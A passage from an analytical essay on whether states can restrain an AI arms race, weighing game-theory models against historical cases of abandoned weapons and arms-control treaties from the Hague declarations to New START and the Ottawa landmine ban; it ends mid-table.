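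This is evidence of growing concern among the public and AI developers, but much weaker evidence of concern among the governments that would have to agree. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In his 2026 memorandum, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as the greater danger. Concern in only one government also isn't enough. If one state puts C at 4 and its rival puts it at 1, the rival races whatever the first state does, so the worried state's best reply is to race too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that both countries must share an assessment of the risk and know that they share it.

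People may also race for reasons that have little to do with their estimate of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and early habits all helped drive unsafe choices. But the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one side can ruin both.

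The payoffs are guesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns readers to rely only on the ranking of the payoffs in its tables. Even the ranking can depend on uncertain numbers. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk on surveys in which researchers disagreed widely. If the risk is 5 percent, the threshold in the worked example rises from C = 2.33 to 9, and if it is 30 percent, the threshold falls to 0.67.

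No one can measure how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it goes ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atomic bomb, saying it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Two leaders with the same information could therefore disagree about whether to race.

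Most of these models also have only two players, but Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually increases the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could compete today, but falling costs will make two-player models less realistic.

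### Drones and targeting software

The case for a joint pause depends on the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides, and most military AI poses no such risk. A drone that finds its own target mainly endangers the people it attacks. If its software fails, it may kill civilians or its owner's troops, which is a serious reason for caution but doesn't threaten both countries' survival.

Its advantages are also easier to see. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and that drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. He expects AI to control a growing share of such weapons, and considers a treaty banning lethal AI drones unwise and unlikely to succeed. Ferguson invests in AI companies, and humans still piloted many of the drones in those figures, but an army would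 be reluctant to give up weapons this effective.

The worked example can represent this case if we remove the catastrophe and subtract 0.1 from the payoff of each state that builds the weapon. If only one state builds, it gets 0.9 and the other gets nothing. Each gets 0.4 if both build and 0.5 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma regardless of how dangerous superintelligence is. Some military uses of AI do threaten both sides, such as automated systems that could start a nuclear war by mistake. A trust dilemma may be a better model for those.

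Restraint is possible even for drones, where states face a prisoner's dilemma, because armed forces compete year after year. Abraham and colleagues explain that players who meet repeatedly, without knowing which round will be the last, can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. With the payoffs above, a state that breaks an agreement gets 0.9 instead of 0.5 for one year, then 0.4 in every later year because its rival builds too. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if the state values a payoff next year at least 80 percent as much as the same payoff this year. The threat fails if cheating stays hidden for long, or if one year's advantage is enough to win a war.

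## Weapons that states dropped or never built

Payoff tables can show when a state would gain by not building a weapon, but not whether states have ever given up weapons that they could have built and expected to be useful. If several have, it isn't always true that a state gains by building a weapon whatever its rivals do. The longest list of possible cases comes from Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who worked on AI governance at the University of Cambridge. Maas says he had about 160 candidates at one point.

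### Maas's survey

Maas sorts his cases partly by whether one state chose restraint alone, several states agreed to it, or outsiders forced it on a state. He also rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case carries over to advanced AI, and he calls these ratings subjective.

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay introducing the project, sorts delays by cause. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy invention, as with the flying shuttle, which reached weavers in 1733 after some five thousand years of weaving. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the mills. Infighting among officials slowed India's nuclear programme and the first Soviet long-range missiles. Other causes are local taste, government policy, and earlier investments that drew money away from a rival design. Most of the weapons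 belong to a separate group of technologies that people deliberately gave up.

Some of the cases are weak. The essay lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, which village gun records contradict. It attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, although poor batteries explain it at least as well. It also counts the end of DARPA's 1980s computing programme, which had missed most of its goals. Maas presents the 160 cases as candidate examples of restraint and says that many need more study.

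*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a similar collection by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It counts a case as a "resisted temptation" only if concern about harm that would not soon fall on the people deciding, such as danger to distant strangers, outweighed a strong incentive. One entry is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, which the collection values at trillions of dollars a year by mid-century. The test excludes a government that drops a weapon only to save money. But it is stricter than necessary for judging whether a state always gains by building a weapon, because a government that abstains out of self-interest is also a counterexample.

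### Death dust

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American science fiction called it death dust in 1941, the same year a US government committee first listed it as a possible use of atomic fission. *Death Dust*, a 2023 book by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, covers the five states known or suspected to have had programmes. None of them deployed the weapon.

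| State | Period | How far it got | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1940s and 1950s | Tests | Production problems, no compelling mission, and competition for money from chemical and nuclear weapons |
| Soviet Union | About ten years from 1947 | Tests of prototypes | Loss of senior supporters, the end of the American programme, rival weapons, bureaucracy and, to a lesser extent, safety |
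| Britain | 1940 to about 1952 | Research | Chemical and nuclear weapons looked better |
| Egypt | Early 1960s | Unclear, since the evidence is circumstantial | Unclear, but not because Egypt was close to a nuclear weapon |
| Iraq | Mid-1980s | Tests of three prototypes | Technical and political obstacles |

Three states built and tested versions of the weapon, but a useful stockpile was much harder to make. According to Kaplan's *Death Dust*, an interview with three of the book's authors, the American programme struggled partly because it chose tantalum-182 as its material. Half of any tantalum-182 decays in about 115 days, so a stockpile would lose almost nine-tenths of its radioactivity in a year. Replacing the decayed material would have taken reactor space that the government wanted for plutonium. Death dust also competed with the atomic bomb for staff, since the same scientists often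 worked on both, as King (2022) points out.

Military officers had little need for radiological weapons because they could already use chemical weapons to kill people or keep an enemy out of an area, and they soon had many more nuclear weapons. Moral objections played little part in ending the radiological programmes, and no treaty stopped them. The United States and the Soviet Union later drafted a ban together but couldn't get it adopted.

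News of American interest helped start the Soviet programme, but American intelligence failed to notice how large that programme was. American supporters of death dust therefore couldn't cite a Soviet threat when they asked for money. If they had known more, the United States might have kept going. This ignorance probably helped both sides stop, although better information about a rival can make an agreement easier to keep.

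Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its case is harder to explain by the availability of better alternatives. But it was using chemical weapons against Iran at the time.

### The nuclear ramjet

In the late 1950s, American engineers on Project Pluto began work on a cruise missile that could fly for days without refuelling. It would use a ramjet, an engine whose own speed forces air into the front, where heat expands the air and drives it out of the back. The heat would come from a nuclear reactor rather than from burning fuel. The missile would fly low and faster than sound, dropping hydrogen bombs on one target after another.

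The engine worked in a ground test in May 1964, producing 513 megawatts, equivalent to more than 35,000 pounds of thrust, according to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission cancelled the project on 1 July, after seven years and $260 million. Some doubt about feasibility remained because nobody had flown the missile, but the reactor had been the hardest part.

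The fact sheet gives two reasons for the decision. The missile would have deafened, flattened and irradiated people along its path, including citizens of allied countries, before it reached an enemy. The Air Force was already deploying ballistic missiles that could do the same job. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that ballistic missiles were faster and that no defence of the time could stop them. *SLAM*, a history on a website about Vought, the company that worked on the airframe, reports that officials in the defence and state departments found the missile "too provocative". It also describes growing opposition to releasing radioactive material into the air anywhere.

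Maas attributes the abandonment of such missiles to concern about risk and to treaty commitments. Concern about risk clearly mattered, but the success of ballistic missiles made that concern much easier to act on. We can't tell from this case what the Air Force would have done if ballistic missiles had kept failing.

The nuclear-powered bomber is weaker evidence. The United States spent about $1 billion on it over 15 years, and a converted B-36 bomber carried a working reactor on dozens of flights, but the reactor never powered the aircraft. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 because a militarily useful version still seemed remote, even though the magazine Aviation Week had wrongly reported in 1958 that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber.

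Russia has since revived the ramjet's basic idea, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and almost unlimited range. Vladimir Putin announced the missile, called Burevestnik, in 2018. He said in 2023 that Russia had tested it successfully, but C4ISRNet's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that many Western experts were sceptical. In October 2025 Russian officials reported a flight of 14,000 kilometres. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that both aircraft that Russia uses to track such tests were at an Arctic airfield in August 2026, which suggested that another test was coming.

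Putin has presented the missile as an answer to American missile defences. The ramjet lost its purpose when ballistic missiles seemed certain to get through, and Russia revived a version of it when it began to doubt that they always would. The pause lasted about half a century, which is a long time in government planning but still fits the weak conclusion that states can only delay a weapon.

### Teller's 10-gigaton bomb

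Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed a far larger one in 1954. It would have yielded 10 gigatons, equivalent to 10 billion tons of TNT. Maas puts this at 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, one member of the committee that heard the proposal was shocked and thought the bomb would contaminate the earth. Another, the physicist Isidor Rabi, called the proposal an advertising stunt.

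The physics may have been sound, since a hydrogen bomb can use one stage to set off a larger one, but the bomb would have been hard to deliver. The most powerful bomb the United States ever deployed yielded about 25 megatons and weighed almost 5 tonnes. At the same ratio, Teller's bomb would have weighed nearly 2,000 tonnes, about sixty times what a B-52 bomber can carry.

It would also have wasted most of its energy. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times more powerful reaches ten times as far and destroys a hundred times the area. A thousand 10-megaton bombs have the same total yield as Teller's bomb, but they could destroy about ten times the area and could be aimed at different targets.

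The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961 but never put it into service. The United States and the Soviet Union both moved to smaller warheads as their missiles became more accurate. Some of the people who rejected Teller's idea were clearly horrified by it, but a general who felt no horror would also have had good reasons to reject it.

### Nuclear programmes that ended

Nuclear weapons in general were clearly feasible and useful, yet Maas finds that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 national programmes they undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so even by the lower count, 22 of the states that undertook or considered a programme don't have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s.

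The count needs care, because "considered" can mean little more than a discussion among officials. It also includes programmes that outsiders ended, such as Iraq's, which stopped because of the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

Sweden is one of the best examples of a state that considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it. It had uranium, reactors and skilled engineers, and its defence research institute began studying the bomb in 1945. Its supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954. Military planners wanted about a hundred small ones to use against a Soviet invasion, for example on ports where troops were boarding ships. In 1958 the government put off the decision and allowed research into protection against nuclear attack, and engineers also learned a good deal about bomb design from this research. Sweden had largely given up the idea by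 the mid-1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

The Swedish government dropped its plans for a nuclear bomb for several reasons. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. Air force officers began to worry that it would take money from new aircraft. The United States opposed a Swedish bomb and sold Sweden reactor fuel on condition that it be used peacefully. Sweden was officially neutral, but its leaders had reason to expect American help in a war. A bomb could still have been useful to a country facing the Soviet Union across the Baltic, but these considerations made it less valuable than what Sweden would have had to give up for it.

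South Africa went further and built six bombs. Its leaders mainly planned to reveal them in a crisis to push Western governments to intervene, rather than use them in battle. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed around the end of 1989. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in 1993. He said they had lost their purpose because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. He also wanted to end the country's isolation. Many people suspect that the white government didn't want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. South Africa shows that a state can dismantle a working weapon, but it did so when its fear of invasion was fading.

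### Why so many states stopped

Alliance guarantees probably explain more of these decisions than cost does. A nuclear programme is expensive, but North Korea and Pakistan built nuclear weapons while they were poor. Germany and Japan, both rich and technically advanced, rely on an American promise to defend them instead of building their own.

Security guarantees are hard to separate from pressure, as South Korea's case shows. The United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly because he doubted that the rest would stay. American officials then warned that the programme would endanger the alliance. This threat helped stop the programme, and in 1976 South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

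Pressure may also prevent weapons programmes from starting. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that American sanctions against nuclear programmes look ineffective because people judge them by the states that went ahead anyway. States that depended on the United States had the most to lose from sanctions, and most of them never started a programme.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate about disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member.

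The treaty's effect is hard to measure, because a government that has already decided against the bomb, as Sweden had, gives up little by signing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though no statistical method can remove the problem completely. The treaty's inspections also give a government some evidence that its neighbours aren't building the bomb, which is a reason not to build one itself, whatever its own intentions were.

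Norms are the hardest cause to isolate. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that the treaty changed how nuclear weapons affected a state's standing. France gained prestige from its first test in 1960, whereas by the 1990s Ukraine could gain standing by giving up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. But Ukraine also needed aid and was under heavy American and Russian pressure. AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* concludes from a wider set of technologies that strong norms can sometimes constrain even valuable technologies, although governments will break those norms if they think they can do so in secret.

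### Whether the dropped weapons were any good

People who think useful weapons can't be stopped can reply that, in most of these cases, states gave up weapons that were useless, too expensive or redundant. Teller's bomb was nearly impossible to deliver, death dust was worse than the alternatives, and ballistic missiles replaced the ramjet. On this view, competition itself led states to cancel these weapons, because a state that wastes money on bad weapons falls behind.

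Maas replies that hindsight hides real choices. People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. When they do come across one, they tend to assume that officials knew it would never work and would otherwise have raced to build it. Yet many people at the time expected these weapons to arrive. Potter and colleagues report, for instance, that some of those who thought about death dust in the 1940s found it horrific but inevitable. Maas also thinks his list may be too short, because it can include only cases that left public records.

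In *No True Scotland*, a later essay on his blog criticalmaas, he returns to the question of which cases count and warns against dismissing awkward ones out of hand. The essay is about premodern societies and adds no weapons to the survey.

Maas is right that memory can mislead, but his reply shows only that some cancelled weapons might have been useful. Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction, since an official who cancelled a weapon to save money may later say he did it for moral reasons. Armed forces often cancel projects for ordinary reasons, so we would expect a long list of cancellations even if no state had ever held back from a useful weapon.

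The objection holds for Teller's bomb and mostly for death dust, although the early enthusiasm for death dust shows that expert predictions of inevitability can be wrong. It holds only partly for the ramjet, because officials cited provocation and the danger to allies as well as the success of missiles. It is weakest for the nuclear programmes, especially Sweden's. Swedish commanders wanted the bomb, Swedish engineers could probably have built one, and the threat that had prompted the programme was still there when the government gave it up.

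If a state leaves a powerful weapon unbuilt because it is "redundant", meaning that an ally or another weapon already protects the state, then the state does not gain by building whatever its rivals do. That is enough to refute the premise for nuclear weapons. But South Korea and Germany can do without a bomb partly because the United States has thousands, so their abstention is less encouraging about the world as a whole. These cases show that most states can abstain from a decisive weapon, but not that every state will.

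### Features that AI lacks

Maas doesn't think his survey shows that restraint on AI is likely. He names several features that seem to have helped states stop on their own and that are weaker in AI. One is long development with an uncertain payoff and no profit along the way. The nuclear ramjet had no customers until the whole missile worked, so a government that cancelled it lost only what it had already spent. AI developers can sell each model while they train the next, so stopping at any stage would cost them revenue.

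Another factor is control by a single institution. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force could end Pluto with one decision because nobody else in the United States was building nuclear missile engines. No American official could end AI development that way. When the Pentagon shut out Anthropic, other companies took over the work.

Maas also lists public aversion, but his 2022 judgement on this may be out of date. In a 2025 poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, most Americans opposed developing superintelligence for now. Opposition in a poll is still much weaker than the revulsion that fallout caused in the early 1960s, when parents learned that radioactive strontium from weapons tests was collecting in their children's teeth.

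All three features are stronger for some military uses than for AI in general. Software that decides which people a drone should kill has few civilian buyers, and a defence ministry can refuse to order it. But much of it is image recognition and navigation software that companies develop for other customers, so a ministry that changed its mind could have a working version far sooner than the United States could have rebuilt Pluto.

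## Weapons banned or limited by treaty

If a state can't count on its rivals to give up a weapon voluntarily, it can ask them to sign a treaty. People who argue that a useful weapon can't be stopped say treaties won't work, because states can't verify or enforce them. Verification and enforcement are separate tasks, and some treaties have provided one without the other.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares more than forty attempts to ban or limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the present. It counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used. Many attempts meet that standard, but the list makes arms control look easier than it is. It includes Tokugawa Japan's supposed ban on firearms, as well as bans on weapons on the moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed, places where few militaries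 wanted them. Bans on weapons that militaries did want are a better test. Scharre and Lamberth also point out that states usually compete in military technology without any agreement.

### The Hague declarations of 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments adopted declarations banning three new weapons: bullets that expand inside the body, shells that spread asphyxiating gas and, for five years, projectiles dropped from balloons. The declarations did not provide for inspections, so a breach would be discovered only in a war.

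The ban on expanding bullets has largely held. Police and hunters use these bullets because they stop a target more reliably than ordinary ones and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. But an army gains little from them, because ordinary rifle bullets also put soldiers out of action. The United States never joined the ban, but its forces have generally not used expanding bullets except in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations.

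The other two declarations failed in the First World War. Governments had renewed the balloon ban in 1907 and added a rule against bombarding undefended towns, but within weeks of the war's start a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany also fired 3,000 shells of chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914 and 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915, with no effect. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles, a defence that applied to the canisters but not to the shells it had fired earlier.

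Both sides were desperate to end the stalemate in the trenches, and gas looked as if it might do so. Mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to Germany's fear that France would use gas first. By the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells.

### Poison gas after 1925

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It let states keep making and storing them, and it had no inspectors. Many governments declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, so in practice the protocol banned only first use.

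During the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but they used almost none of it on European battlefields. There were a few incidents in Poland, which may have been unauthorised or accidental. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, and Japan used gas in China, but Germany and Britain did not use it against each other, even while they were destroying each other's cities.

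The Geneva Protocol explains little of the restraint in using gas during the Second World War, since the United States and Japan had signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s. A better explanation is that the First World War had shown the limits of gas. It had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of that war's dead, because soldiers soon had masks. Gas was still somewhat useful, because soldiers in masks saw badly, breathed with difficulty and shot less accurately. British planners intended to use it if Germany invaded, but on occupied ports, where dockworkers had no protection, rather than on the beaches, where they expected explosives to work better. They also knew that Germany would retaliate with gas.

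Germany had a better reason to use gas than the Allies realised, because its chemists had discovered nerve agents. These were far more lethal than mustard gas, and the Allies had none. In 1943 a leading German chemist told Hitler, wrongly, that the Allies probably had them too. The threat of retaliation therefore deterred Germany partly because it overestimated the Allies' chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the protocol. It bans developing, making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and requires members to destroy their stocks under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Scharre and Lamberth report that members had destroyed 99 percent of declared stocks by 2022. The United States destroyed the last of its stocks in 2023. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another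 member state, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

In nearly every violation since 1925, the victims had no gas of their own, or far less than the attacker. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it on a large scale in the 1980s, against Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 brought threats of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up 1,300 tons of chemicals. But it kept some back, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, who have no chemical weapons. Russia denied it.

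### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Countries that joined seemed to give up little military advantage, because biological weapons act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States had already renounced them in 1969. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

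The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government raised the matter the next year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading campaigner against biological weapons, considered that explanation plausible until the early 1990s, when his team mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior scientist had defected to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

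A programme of that size ran for about two decades and had a fatal accident in a large city, yet outside experts still disagreed about whether it existed. This is the best historical evidence for the premise that states can't verify a ban. The same fermenters can grow vaccines or weapons, and a stockpile fits in a few buildings. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research.

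Fear of a weapon doesn't solve this problem. Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that states often accept limits once they see an extreme risk, and give the 1972 convention as one example. Alarm among scientists and governments helped produce the treaty. But Soviet officials had heard the same warnings, and their fear that the Americans were cheating gave them a reason to continue their weapons program.

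The ban on biological weapons still had some value. No army is known to have used them on a large scale since 1972, and the United States kept to the treaty.

### Battleships and nuclear missiles

In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to avoid a ruinously expensive arms race. It limited the total tonnage of their battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. For every 5 tons that Britain and the United States could each have, Japan could have 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. Most admirals at the time believed battleships decided wars at sea, so the treaty restricted a weapon all five navies valued highly.

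The treaty had no inspectors either, but they seemed unnecessary because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch. The limits lasted 14 years. Navies competed in cruisers instead, until another treaty limited those in 1930. Japan resented its smaller share, gave notice in 1934, and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. The next year it started work on the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Battleships had been easy to count partly because nobody was trying very hard to hide them, but Japan hid the Yamato's hull behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated the ship for much of the war that followed.

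The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons by number and type. In 1972 they froze construction of launchers for intercontinental missiles and restricted missile defences. In 1987 they banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors watched. In 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range forces.

New START, the last treaty in this series, came into force in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged thousands of notices about missile and bomber movements. These checks worked well while they lasted. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used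 verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement, although weaker earlier systems had failed badly.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to its limits. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) explains that the treaty's expiry in February 2026 left Russia and the United States without a limit on their long-range forces for the first time in decades. It also mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides were not talking.

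China has little reason to accept equal treatment, because it has just more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three countries' presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits (the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Vladimir Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Donald Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up, and said this was hard for him. In a small change, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that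 the other two countries make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

New START ended because the two governments had fallen out over a war and disagreed about a third country, not because one side had secretly built a larger force. The 1987 missile treaty ended over a violation. The United States detected Russian tests of a banned missile, publicly accused Russia in 2014, and left the treaty in 2019 when Russia would not give the missile up. Verification worked, but enforcement failed because the only penalty available was to end the treaty.

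### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, when such weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company was advertising a portable model, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes but then dropped the project. The ban has no inspectors, but no army is known to have fielded a blinding laser since.

The ban on blinding lasers is narrow. An army may still use lasers to dazzle soldiers temporarily, guide bombs and measure distances, even if these uses sometimes injure eyes by accident. Armies therefore lose very little by complying, so the case is weak evidence about weapons that are hard to replace. It does show that states can ban a weapon before it is widely used, when no soldiers depend on it and few officials have a stake in it.

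### Landmines

The ban on anti-personnel landmines replaced rules that had failed. A 1980 agreement allowed mines but required armies to keep them away from civilians, for example by marking minefields. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, many of them unmarked. Campaigners pressed for a complete ban, and 122 countries signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. Members may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and report their progress, though no inspection agency checks the reports. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

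Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, for the treaty's results. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Then five members on or near Russia's border left. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland left first, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. The remaining 162 members include most of Europe.

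Finland, which has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, thought hard before giving up mines. It joined the treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million of them. It now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). In *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), the Swedish Defence Research Agency found several causes for the reversal, including political changes in Finland and the United States. The most important was that, after watching the war in Ukraine, Finnish officials had revised their view of how Russia fights. This is another example of what Dafoe calls vicarious selection, since Finland changed course mainly because of a war between other countries.

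The withdrawals have not yet caused many casualties. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) partly blames new use and production. But ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the rise came from Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had been a member of the treaty.

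### Why some bans held

The simplest explanation is that states give up weapons they don't much need. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban, and weigh it against how horrible the weapon seems. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states have given up gas much more easily because it is less useful. But low value can't be the whole explanation, since gas still has advantages against troops and much greater ones against civilians.

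Fear of retaliation explains why those advantages went unused in Europe, and why states have so often used gas against people who could not retaliate. But this kind of restraint is fragile. At the start of the Second World War, Hitler forbade air attacks that might provoke Britain into bombing German cities, though he bombed Warsaw, whose defenders had little means of striking back. On 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz began within weeks.

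The political scientist Richard Price thinks explanations based on fear and low value leave out something important. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he pointed out that many weapons, such as crossbows and submarines, caused outrage when they were new and later became normal, but gas never did. He traced this partly to the 1899 declaration, which failed to prevent the use of gas but marked it as a separate and shameful kind of weapon before anyone had used it effectively. Governments that later used gas had to justify doing so or lie about it.

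Nina Tannenwald made a similar argument in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945, and later fought North Vietnam and Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. She found evidence that American officials came to regard a nuclear attack as something a civilised country doesn't do, and that those who disagreed felt they couldn't say so openly.

The best evidence for a taboo is restraint toward an enemy who can't retaliate, but that evidence is ambiguous. By 1945 Japan could do little to answer an American gas attack. The United States didn't use gas, but its planners were considering it for an invasion of Japan when Japan surrendered. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam either, but its leaders also worried about China and the Soviet Union. The public may hold the nuclear taboo less strongly than the officials Tannenwald studied.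 In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 percent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

The stigma against a weapon also depends more on history than on how much harm the weapon does. It isn't obvious why a laser that blinds a soldier is worse than a shell that kills him. Armies may not use tear gas as a method of warfare, even though police may use it on a crowd. Modern bans on chemical and biological weapons grew out of an ancient revulsion against poison, and a new technology may have no such tradition.

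Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on clarity. They take from the strategist Thomas Schelling the idea that enemies who can't negotiate can still settle on a rule if it is simple enough. "No gas" is simple enough, but "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Rules that allowed a weapon but limited its use mostly collapsed in wartime. Naval law, for example, required a warship to warn a merchant vessel and see to its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its concealment, which was its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on submarines that seemed hostile. Germany roughly followed the rules at the start of both world wars, then abandoned them. The United States, which had protested against German submarine attacks in the First World War, ordered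 unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

The table sets these explanations against the main cases. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | How useful the weapon seemed | Could the other side reply in kind? | Clear line? | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
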